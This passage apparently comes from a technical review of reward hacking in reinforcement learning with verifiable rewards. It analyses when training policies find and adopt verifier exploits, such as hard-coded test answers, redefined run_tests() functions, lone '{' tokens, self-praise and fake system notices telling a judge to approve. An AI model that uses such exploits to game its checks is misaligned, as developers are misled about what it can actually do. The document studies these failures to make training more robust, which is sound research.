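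Sun and colleagues demonstrated the effect with honest solutions. They adapted puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots, and invented a new programming syntax for them so that no model could have seen the answers. Their 4-billion-parameter starting model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. When they trained it with a pass/fail reward, it made no progress because it had no successes to reinforce.

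They then rewarded the fraction of test cases that each program passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test. When they switched back to the pass/fail reward at that point, the policy occasionally succeeded. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Partial credit only had to make success likely enough for the policy to learn from the pass/fail reward.

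An exploit can benefit in the same way, but only if the partial credit leads towards it, as it does for hard-coded test answers. In the five-step example, an ordinary checker gives no credit for the object that equals everything until the agent returns it. The success rate alone can mislead someone monitoring a run. During the 450 quiet steps, which contained about 345,000 rollouts, a developer who looked only at that rate would have seen almost nothing happening.

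### When the probability changes during training

The policy changes at every step, and p changes with it. If the exploit has probability pₜ at step t and there are n rollouts per step, the chance of at least one hit becomes

1 − e^(−n × (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …))

Most of the sum comes from the steps at which the exploit is most likely. If the probability rises during training, an early estimate is far too low, as in the auditor's case above.

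If the probability of sampling the exploit falls during training, even an endless run may never find it. Suppose the probability starts at one in a million and halves every 50 steps because the policy is settling into another way of answering. With 768 rollouts per step, the expected number of hits over an infinitely long run is 0.056, and the chance of finding the exploit is about 5%. Almost all of that chance comes from the first 200 steps. The claim that training finds every hole in the limit therefore holds only if the search keeps trying unusual outputs.

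Premise 2 therefore depends on how RLVR affects the range of outputs a model produces. Researchers have debated this since 2025, focusing mostly on correct answers.

### Whether RLVR extends a model's range

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

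Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR raises the probability of solutions the model could already produce and adds no new ones. To check whether the untrained models were just guessing, they read one model's reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. They also raised the trained model's sampling temperature to make its outputs more varied, but it still covered fewer problems than the untrained model.

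*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ProRL v2 with its starting model problem by problem, using up to 16,384 attempts per problem. ProRL v2 solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Both solved another 2,388. On one set of hard graph-coloring puzzles, an earlier ProRL model had a first-attempt accuracy of 96%, up from 12% before training, but with 2,048 attempts the model solved every puzzle both before and after training.

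Wu and colleagues also point out that a language model gives every possible token a nonzero probability. Every finite output is therefore possible before training begins. Training cannot make new outputs possible, but it can raise an output's probability from negligible to high enough that the output appears in practice. Whether a problem is "outside the model's range" therefore depends on how many attempts the model gets.

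The opposing evidence comes mainly from unfamiliar tasks. Liu and colleagues reported that a model trained with ProRL, their recipe for prolonged training, solved puzzles on which the starting model did badly. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, ProRL's range kept growing on some difficult tasks and levelled off on others. In the clearest case, Manufactoria, the model went from no successes in 12,800 attempts to nearly complete mastery. By the 3/n rule, its starting probability of success could still have been up to 1 in 4,300, though the failure of pass/fail training suggests the true figure was much lower.

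*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k is a flawed measure because it gives credit for right answers reached by faulty reasoning. Under a stricter measure that also requires correct reasoning, the trained models did better than the base models at every k. This result conflicts with the hand check by Yue and colleagues, which covered only a small number of problems.

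Work from 2026 has narrowed the disagreement. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the starting model had failed 256 times in a row. Ordinary RLVR made a fair number of them solvable, but as training continued, the model stopped solving a growing number of other problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes ordering the training problems in a curriculum, because problems that no rollout solves give no reward. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise argues that widening the range of problems a model can solve requires adding something to RLVR, such as a curriculum, search, tools, or training on a stronger model's solutions.

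*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RLVR models with their starting models, which had already learned to reason at length. Yang measured each trained model's score on the problems that its starting model had answered wrongly in all eight attempts, then subtracted the starting model's score on the problems that the trained model had answered wrongly in all eight. The difference was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Many apparent gains were luck. Only the trained model had solved 144 of the physics problems, and five of these gains held up on closer inspection. Yang gave the starting model 56 more attempts at 121 of the 144 problems, and it solved 87.

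A month later, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) offered an explanation that fits both sides. The researchers trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on different selections of mathematics problems. On a benchmark of olympiad problems, the starting model reached a pass@128 of 68.8%. Training lowered this to 66.4% on easy problems and 67.9% on the full mixture, but raised it to 69.9% on hard problems alone. When they continued the hard-only training from 512 to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell, but it kept rising on problems that the starting model could not solve. The model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve easy ones. It forgets more than it learns when the subject is familiar, but has little to forget when the subject is unfamiliar.

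To measure how far RLVR moves a model, Nguyen and colleagues also approximated each trained model by a straight-line extrapolation from its starting weights. The approximation was nearly exact for four models trained with reinforcement learning, with a divergence between 0.04 and 0.13, but the divergence exceeded 12 for two models trained on worked examples. This suggests that ordinary RLVR mostly reuses what the starting model has already learned.

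On balance, the evidence favors Yue and colleagues when the standard recipe is used on familiar subjects. Manufactoria is a counterexample to the stronger claim that RLVR can never make a practically absent solution common.

### What the dispute implies for exploits

If RLVR mainly sharpens, the exploits to worry about are those that the starting model already produces occasionally. A developer could find many of them in advance by sampling that model heavily, and the very rare ones would tend to become rarer still. But sharpening would make an exploit common once it is in the sample. For example, Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics for up to sixty updates and tried five ways of teaching it to set problems up correctly. One of them rewarded the set-up directly, and the policy learned to game the scorer, even though reinforcement learning hardly ever solved a new physics problem.

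If RLVR can extend the range of solutions a model can sample, developers would have to repeat any audit of the starting model during training. The hard problems that extend this range also have the fewest honest successes, so an exploit there has little competition for reward.

Whichever side is right, the pass@k results also understate how likely a training run is to sample a rare exploit. Pass@256 gives each problem 256 attempts. If an exploit had a probability of 1 in 10,000 per attempt on every problem, it would turn up on a given problem only 2.5% of the time. In 76,800 training rollouts, it would appear about eight times.

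A right answer usually solves one problem, while an exploit may work on all of them. Sun and colleagues had 742 training puzzles, so in 76,800 rollouts each puzzle gets about 100. If a solution fits only one puzzle and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sampled in any given rollout of that puzzle, it has about a 10% chance of appearing in those 100. An exploit with the same probability that works on every puzzle would appear about 77 times across all the rollouts. Evidence that RLVR rarely solves new problems is therefore weak evidence that it rarely finds general exploits, though it is better evidence about exploits that have to be tailored to each problem.

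### Models that reason about the checker

The figure of 10⁻¹⁵ for a five-step exploit assumed that the steps are independent, but they probably are not for a model that writes out its reasoning. Once the model has written that the tests seem to rely on the equality operator, the remaining steps follow from a plan. The correct calculation multiplies the probabilities of each step given the ones before it.

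Suppose the model generates the idea of attacking the checker in one rollout out of a thousand, and each of the four remaining steps then succeeds half the time. The exploit then has a probability of about 1 in 16,000 per rollout, about 60 billion times higher than if the steps were independent. A run of 76,800 rollouts would contain about five such exploits.

Gains in skill also have a large effect. A weaker model might have the same idea equally often but succeed at each of the four later steps only 1% of the time. Its probability of completing the exploit would be 10⁻¹¹, which no realistic run would sample. Raising the success rate from 1% to 50% on each step multiplies that probability by 50⁴, or 6.25 million.

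The calculation still applies only if the model thinks of the exploit. The research group EleutherAI has found that a model's propensity to exploit a verifier can be far lower than its ability to do so. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a testbed of about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier checks the same submissions. The easiest exploit is to insert a particular string as a comment. In one of the hardest, the submitted program alters the inputs from which the checker then computes the expected answers. Every problem description includes a hint, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

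These conditions favor the exploits, yet Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned them very slowly or not at all. EleutherAI varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and in some runs gave the model a second try with feedback from its first. In the run it shows in detail, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Much of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the tests missed. The models learned the exploits faster only when the prompt told them to look for exploits, a setup EleutherAI considered too unlike ordinary training to be useful.

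Lack of ability does not explain this well, because two models that were about equally able to find exploits used them at very different rates. EleutherAI later fine-tuned larger models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

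The djinn result is the best evidence here against the claim that any run will soon find whatever exploit is available. It shows that an exploit can stay rare through a whole training run even when it has been described and works. But the models were fairly small, the runs were ones a small group could afford, and the Manufactoria runs show that a long flat stretch can precede a sudden rise.

### Estimating a probability too small to sample

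If an exploit is too rare to observe, a developer might still estimate its probability and multiply by the planned number of rollouts. In a later study, EleutherAI tried this with *importance sampling*, a method that makes a rare event more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits and saved copies of it along the way. They trained it on worked examples instead of using reinforcement learning, which made the experiments cheaper and the outcome more predictable.

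The method has three parts:

1. Put a few words that lead towards an exploit at the start of the model's reasoning, and let the model continue.
2. Count how often the continuation ends in an exploit.
3. Weight each exploit by how likely the model was to write those opening words itself, compared with how likely the source of the words was to produce them.

The words came from a second copy of the model that had learned to write exploits without reasoning. When this copy was allowed to reason again, it produced openings that were fairly plausible outputs for the original model. At the first checkpoint, a typical five-word opening had a probability of about 1 in 7 million, and about 4% of such openings led to an exploit. One such opening therefore adds about 6 in a billion to the total probability of an exploit.

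EleutherAI compared these estimates with plain sampling, using 64 attempts per problem for the early checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the importance sampling estimate of the exploit rate was 3 in a billion, while the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. If the rate stayed constant, a run of 76,800 rollouts would produce practically no exploits at the estimated rate and about 22 at the measured rate. The early estimates were too low by a factor of 100 to 100,000. The estimates came close to the measured rate only once exploits were common enough to count directly.

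This happened because there are many routes to an exploit, and the researchers had sampled the wrong ones. Their openings made the model think about cheating, but most early exploits involved no such thought. EleutherAI searched the model's reasoning for words like "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, the reasoning behind three of the four exploits contained none of these words, and at the next checkpoint the same was true of 35 of 56. Much later, it was true of only 17% of 192. The exploits seem to have started as accidents and become deliberate later in training.

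This qualifies the argument from reasoning, although planning may matter more for complicated exploits. In this comparison, four kinds of exploit did not appear until the fourth checkpoint, and they were generally more complicated than the early ones. But these models had learned from examples of exploits, and under reinforcement learning, accidental and planned exploits could appear in a different order.

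The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Over the first few checkpoints, the trend separated six cases in which an exploit later appeared in more than 10% of outputs from ten in which it did not. EleutherAI warns that this was an easy test, because most of the ten came from models that had never trained on exploits. A developer would need to distinguish such cases within a single reinforcement learning run, and for exploits that nobody had listed.

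### Flaws that reward something good answers already do

A policy can also move towards an exploit because the exploit is similar to good work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with language-model judges that score answers against a written list of criteria, or rubric. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and health questions. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a single irrelevant feature chosen for the experiment. The features were particular words, a particular layout, a blessing or similar friendly phrase, and praise for the answer itself.

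Because the two scores were separate, the researchers could see when the policy began to exploit the bonus. They defined onset as the step at which the gap between the total and normal scores had become large and the feature had become frequent among the highest-scoring answers. They repeated this with 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result.

They also measured how strongly each feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, before the use of any exploit had risen sharply. They used the *odds ratio*, which is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it. If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones contain a phrase, the ratio is 0.25 / 0.11, or about 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers.

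| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | friendly phrase | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, a lower odds ratio always meant a later onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it accompanies. If the feature accompanies poor answers, they suggest, the normal score works against it, and the policy needs more exploration before the bonus outweighs the normal score. The ordering held when they changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

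Six runs on one small model are too few to settle the cause. An odds ratio measures association but not how common the feature was at the start, which should matter a great deal according to the formula above. The two remaining runs suggest that frequency does matter. The policy never learned to exploit the friendly phrase on the instruction tasks or the layout on the health questions. Wang and colleagues think this is because those features were too rare there, and that the policy might have found them with longer training.

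The model's ability to produce a feature affected how fast the exploit spread after onset. When simply asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the words, the friendly phrases and the self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the layout only 66% of the time. The layout exploit was also the only one that spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the high-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus.

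For premise 2, the range from step 68 to step 478 means the length of a run can determine whether the policy finds a given flaw at all. A 400-step run would have ended before either self-praise exploit took off, and its developers could have concluded that the judge had no such weakness. An odds ratio from the first 60 steps would have given them some warning, but only about a feature they already suspected and the policy was already producing.

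## How an accepted exploit becomes the usual behaviour

An exploit can appear during a run and earn reward without ever becoming the model's usual behaviour. Premise 3 holds only if the rewards make the exploit more common until it is an ordinary output. The effect of each reward depends on what the other rollouts in the group earned.

### The value of one acceptance

Suppose the verifier accepts a share q of the 8 rollouts in a group. The average reward is then q, and an accepted rollout beats it by 1 − q. Common training software divides by n − 1 instead of n when it calculates a standard deviation, which gives √(8q(1 − q)/7). Dividing 1 − q by this gives the rollout's *advantage*, the score that GRPO uses to decide how strongly to reinforce it:

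√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

| Accepted rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted one | Advantage of each rejected one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |

In a group of eight rollouts, the positive advantages add up to 2.47 whether one rollout succeeds or seven do. A lone success gets all of it, while each of seven gets a seventh. On a task that the policy cannot solve, the lone success is usually an exploit, so hard and impossible tasks favour exploits. Some GRPO variants skip the division by the standard deviation, but a lone success still gets seven times the advantage that each of seven successes gets (0.875 versus 0.125).

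Impossible tasks get into training sets by accident. Gupta and Joshi describe an attempt to repair weak test suites for coding tasks with tests written by language models. In 61.9% of cases the new tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution. An honest solver can't pass such a task, so only an exploit can earn the reward.

### Competition with correct answers

On solvable tasks, GRPO makes both correct answers and the exploit more likely, and the two compete for probability. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled this kind of competition in *Rate or Fate?*. They grouped the possible answers to a question into a few methods and wrote equations for how each method's probability changes on average. In these equations, the more common of two equally rewarded methods grows faster, and the most common one ends up with all the probability.

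Rad and colleagues derived this for correct methods, but an exploit that the verifier always accepts earns the same reward as a correct method and follows the same equations. Suppose a policy has ten correct methods, each with a probability of 2%, and one exploit with a probability of 3%. Correct answers are nearly seven times as common as the exploit, but the exploit becomes the usual behaviour because it is more common than any single correct method. If one correct method started at 5%, that method would become the usual behaviour instead.

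In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the outcome also depended on the starting share of exploits. When that share was 0.1, acceptance and correctness both rose throughout the recorded period, but when it was 0.5, acceptance rose while correctness fell. In both cases, the verifier accepted two-thirds of the outputs at the start.

An exploit and a correct answer do not always compete, because one output can contain both. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded the word "Certainly", their models learned to open with it and then mostly did the sum correctly. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the correct verifier. The exploit had not replaced correct answers, but once nearly every output earned the reward, the reward provided little signal for improving the policy.

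### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

Many developers limit how far training can move the policy by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximises the penalised reward on a single task. Setting the derivative with respect to each output's probability to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, gives

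final probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

With pass/fail rewards, this multiplies the probability of every accepted output by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

Training multiplies the probabilities of an exploit and a correct answer by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change. Suppose the starting model solves a task 20% of the time and exploits the verifier once in a million attempts. Even with a very weak penalty, the exploit rate rises to only about 5 in a million, because correct answers gain nearly all the probability that wrong ones lose.

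On an impossible task, no correct answers take up that probability, so the odds of the exploit against all other outputs rise from one in a million to e^(1/β) in a million. The exploit makes up more than half of all outputs once e^(1/β) is greater than a million. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so this happens when β is below 1/13.8, or about 0.072.

| β | Final probability of an exploit that starts at one in a million |
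|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 100%, in effect |

Actual penalties are often well below this threshold. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used β = 0.001 by default for training on coding tasks, and some of the other experiments below had no penalty. GRPO weakens the penalty further because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. The standard deviation of pass/fail rewards is never much above 0.5, so this widens the gap between an accepted and a rejected rollout from 1 to about 2 or more.

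For the ratio to stay unchanged, the two kinds of output must also earn exactly the same reward. If the verifier rejects a tenth of the correct answers at random but always accepts the exploit, the expected rewards are 0.9 and 1, and the ratio shifts towards the exploit by a factor of e^(0.1/β), or about 22,000 when β is 0.01. In the example of the solvable task, the exploit would end at about 10% instead of 5 in a million. False rejections can therefore make an exploit much more common, even though they seem the milder kind of error.

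This formula gives the end point of a search that has tried every output, but a real run may never sample a one-in-a-million exploit. Training may not preserve the ratio, either. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with very simple language models, which choose each symbol from the previous one alone. Despite the penalty, training made nearly all outputs acceptable but concentrated them on a few, and the result was the same for all eight starting models. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this narrowing to the goal of maximising expected reward. The penalty only counteracts the narrowing, and developers have to tune it carefully.

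Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved that under an idealised version of GRPO with a penalty, the probability of success settles above its starting value. "Success" means acceptance by the verifier, so the result also applies to false acceptances, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

### Which exploit a policy adopts first

These calculations assume known probabilities. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether exposure measured before training could predict which loophole a policy would exploit. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

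Lyu and colleagues used seven language-model judges as verifiers, each comparing an answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. Earlier work had found 14 kinds of worthless answer that fool such judges, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", and a fake system notice with an instruction to approve the answer. They gave each judge a typical example of each kind on 471 problems. One judge accepted "{" on 63% of the problems. Another accepted "{" on 84.7% but almost none of the other kinds, and a third accepted no kind on more than 0.4%.

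Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, matched any of the 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with the worthless patterns. Each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these doses across three starting policies so that every pattern got every dose. They then sampled each policy 4,000 times per set of problems to measure the propensities, and recorded the exposures before training began.

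They ran GRPO for 300 steps with 256 rollouts per step and no drift penalty. The judge supplied the only reward, while a hidden rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct. They defined onset as the point when the share of wrong answers that followed one pattern and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

At least one pattern reached onset in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to reach onset had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-acceptance rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs it had neither the highest false-acceptance rate nor the highest propensity, but the product of the two was higher than for any other pattern.

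The false-acceptance rate alone still helped predict which patterns policies exploited. Lyu and colleagues calculated how often each measure ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one. In the runs with the four main judges, exposure did so 97.4% of the time, the false-acceptance rate 93.7%, and propensity 84.7%. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did so only 37.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For example, one judge was 97.9% accurate, and the model it was built from was 93.3% accurate. Policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems but the less accurate one in only one, because the more accurate judge accepted "{" and "Thought process:" far more often.

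Six additional runs tested the product more directly. Each starting policy had learned only two patterns, one with the higher propensity and one with the higher false-acceptance rate. Here are two of these runs, both with the same judge:

| Run | Pattern | Propensity | False-acceptance rate | Exposure | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Appeal to authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | step 60 |
| A | Claim that a proof exists | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | none |
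| B | Claim that a proof exists | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | step 60 |
| B | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | none |

In run A, the first pattern the policy exploited was one that the judge accepted less often than the claim of a proof. In run B, the policy exploited the claim of a proof first, even though it produced another pattern more often. Exposure correctly identified the first exploited pattern in all six runs.

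### How many rewards it takes

In the main runs, each pattern appeared in between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before its onset. This gives a rough threshold for calling a hole reachable, at least in this set-up. The example in the first section, with about six rewarded exploits in 500 steps, falls far short of it. If onset takes a roughly fixed number of rewards, doubling the exposure should roughly halve the steps before onset. The results fit this, with onset close to 281 steps divided by the exposure.

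Lyu and colleagues' unseeded run shows how premise 2 can hold while premise 3 fails. Against the judge that accepted "{" on 63% of problems, the policy wrote only 5 answers matching any listed pattern in 76,800 rollouts, and none of the patterns became common. The judge was exploitable and the policy had produced exploits or come close, but so rarely that training had almost nothing to amplify.

A longer run might have amplified patterns with lower exposure. No pattern in the main runs reached onset with an exposure below 1.92, but the fit predicts onset at about step 281 for an exposure of 1, just before these runs ended. If the fit held at lower exposures, a 3,000-step run could amplify a pattern with an exposure of about 0.1. The unseeded policy would need around 10,000 steps to reach onset, even against a judge that accepted everything. This extrapolation is risky because a rare pattern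 may fade before it is rewarded enough times, and seeded patterns generally became rarer unless the judge accepted them.

Exposure was less useful after the first onset. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern, which the judge accepted more often, reached onset 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. At the start, most attempts in a group are honest, so both patterns can earn more than the average reward. Once an exploit that works 61% of the time fills the group, the average reward is 0.61, and an exploit that works 90% of the time has the advantage. The stronger exploit can take over only if the policy still produces it. In run A, the policy had already stopped producing the stronger exploit, claiming a proof, so the weaker one remained.

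A policy that has found one hole may therefore go on to use another, but only if the first exploit sometimes fails.

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a rule blocking one pattern, and predicted the outcomes beforehand. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in three of the four. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that had originally come first, another took its place, and onset came only 10 and 20 steps later.

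The evidence is limited to one small policy, 300-step runs and 14 patterns that researchers already knew. The 12 runs with an onset came from only three starting policies, and the main experiment replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples with worthless answers. The two-pattern runs are more realistic, since they replaced only 3% to 3.8%. Fine-tuning data can contain exploits that nobody added deliberately. Gupta and Joshi describe six models that researchers fine-tuned on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained exploits. Two of the six began exploiting the verifier within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. But because Lyu and colleagues seeded the exploits, their experiment doesn't measure how often a policy comes to produce one by itself.

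### The effect of difficulty

Lyu and colleagues also tested the prediction about hard tasks. They sampled the original policy eight times on each problem. Problems it solved once or twice went into a hard set, and those it solved five to seven times went into an easy set. They then compared twelve pairs of runs, where the two runs in each pair differed only in which set they used. In seven pairs, the policy adopted an exploit on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On easy problems, the policy did not adopt even patterns with exposures up to 9.4.

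The judges were equally strict on easy and hard problems, accepting 14.7% of the worthless patterns on each. But in the first ten steps, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19% to 23% of all responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. By the advantage formula, each accepted exploit therefore received an advantage about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems.

Difficulty matters even more for an exploit that sometimes fails. If the verifier accepts it with probability f, its average advantage is proportional to

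(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

which is positive only if f is greater than q. Take an exploit that works 63% of the time. When the verifier accepts 21% of all responses, its average advantage is about +1.0. When the verifier accepts 64%, it is slightly below zero, and training makes the exploit rarer. Lyu and colleagues found that replacing the false-acceptance rate with this advantage improved their predictions, mainly because it explained the easy problems.

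This also explains why, in an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the policy did not learn to exploit a trigger word that worked only half the time. Their policies could reach about 90% accuracy on the sums, so an honest attempt soon earned the reward more often than the trigger word did. Being good at its task gives a policy some protection against unreliable exploits, but little against one that always works.

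The hard and easy problems in Lyu and colleagues' experiment came largely from different collections, so they differed in more than difficulty. Other work mostly supports the same conclusion. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five finished models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 Codex, in games with deliberately planted exploits. For most of the models, the exploit rate rose steadily with difficulty. In a coding study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy could overwrite the program that graded it. Its first attempts failed and it stopped trying for a while, but it later tried again and succeeded, most readily when honest solutions rarely earned reward.

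*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. All the models it tested exploited the tests less often on LeetCode problems than on HumanEval, an easier set. The paper's explanation is that exploits are also harder to carry out on harder problems. The effect of difficulty therefore depends on the exploit. Outputting a lone "{" takes no more skill on an olympiad problem than on simple arithmetic, but writing a program that passes the visible tests without solving the problem may take a lot of work.

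### How the training recipe changes the timing

Lyu and colleagues used one training recipe, while Deng and colleagues compared 33 in a much larger set of experiments, with 325 runs and more than 19 million rollouts. They trained Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems, mostly using GRPO with groups of 16. In one setup, the verifier called a function named run_tests(), and a policy could pass every test by writing its own version of that function. In another, the verifier also accepted programs that passed only the examples shown in the problem.

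Deng and colleagues defined onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts exploited the verifier, a much later stage than the five-point rise above. They found that the initial exploit rate did not determine when onset occurred. Some policies with a higher initial rate reached onset later than others with a lower one. The same starting policy also reached it at very different times under different learning rates, problem orders and numbers of rollouts per problem.

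This is consistent with the results on exposure. Lyu and colleagues mostly compared exploits within the same run, with the same learning rate and tasks, while Deng and colleagues compared whole runs. A measurement of exposure can show which hole a policy is likely to exploit first without reliably predicting when that will happen under a different training recipe.

Onset came earlier with more rollouts per problem. Deng and colleagues point out that a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit. Another reason is that a lone success has a larger advantage in a larger group. The advantage is (n − 1)/√n in a group of n, which is 3.75 for a group of 16 and 7.9 for a group of 64. GRPO averages over the group, so each rollout in the larger group counts for a quarter as much, but the group is about four times as likely to contain the exploit. These two effects roughly cancel, so the larger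 advantage roughly doubles the average push towards a rare exploit on an otherwise unsolved problem.

The order of the problems also mattered. Starting with easy problems, as developers often do, led to an earlier onset than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems come last, and correct solutions to them are rare and compete less with exploits.

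They also built a simulator, SimHack, to predict onset without running the full training. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, an exploit and anything else. At each simulated step, it samples some rollouts and updates the probabilities, including those for problems it did not sample. The researchers fitted the update rule to ten runs of the smaller model, then predicted the median onset for eight recipes on the larger one, with an average error of 11.3%. Using the median of five real runs to predict the median of another five with the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%. Chance alone evidently changes onset a lot, so a single run without exploits is weak evidence that a recipe is safe.

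An exploit learned on an impossible task can spread to solvable ones. The simulator represents this by updating other problems as well, whereas the drift-penalty calculation left it out by treating each task separately. Deng and colleagues ranked problems by how strongly an exploit on one raised the exploit rate on others. The top-ranked problem was a grid-colouring task for which the policy had written a program that returned the expected answers for three grid sizes and 0 for everything else. Such hard-coding was at first much rarer than programs that were simply wrong but passed the examples, but it eventually dominated.

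The simulator also helped to delay exploits. Deng and colleagues used it to choose four problem orders, then tested them in real training. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, and the share of correct solutions before onset was slightly higher. The verifier still had the same holes, so premise 1 remained true and the new orders only delayed the point at which premise 4 holds.

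### Why random errors mislead

Rad and colleagues, however, showed mathematically that random verifier errors do not change the outcome of training as long as the verifier accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. They call the difference between the two rates J. If J is positive, correct answers eventually take over, and noise only slows this down. With a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect verifier. At a J of zero the policy drifts without learning, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers.

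They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems for 1,410 steps while randomly flipping some of the verifier's decisions. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
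| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The change of direction around zero is striking. The noisy runs had not caught up when training ended, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether they would have, so the experiment does not show that noise only slows learning. The Llama model that collapsed with 30% of its rewards flipped had a J of 0.4, so the rule has at least one apparent exception.

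If a verifier has a hole, meaning a set of wrong answers that it always accepts, the coin-flip assumption fails and J can change during training. Suppose that the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects every wrong answer outside the hole. If 1% of wrong answers fall into the hole at first, the false-acceptance rate is 1% and J is 0.89, which looks excellent. But an exploit earns an average reward of 1, while a correct answer earns 0.9. Training moves probability from ordinary wrong answers to both correct answers and exploits. As exploits make up more of the remaining wrong answers, the false-acceptance rate climbs towards 100% and J falls towards −0.1.

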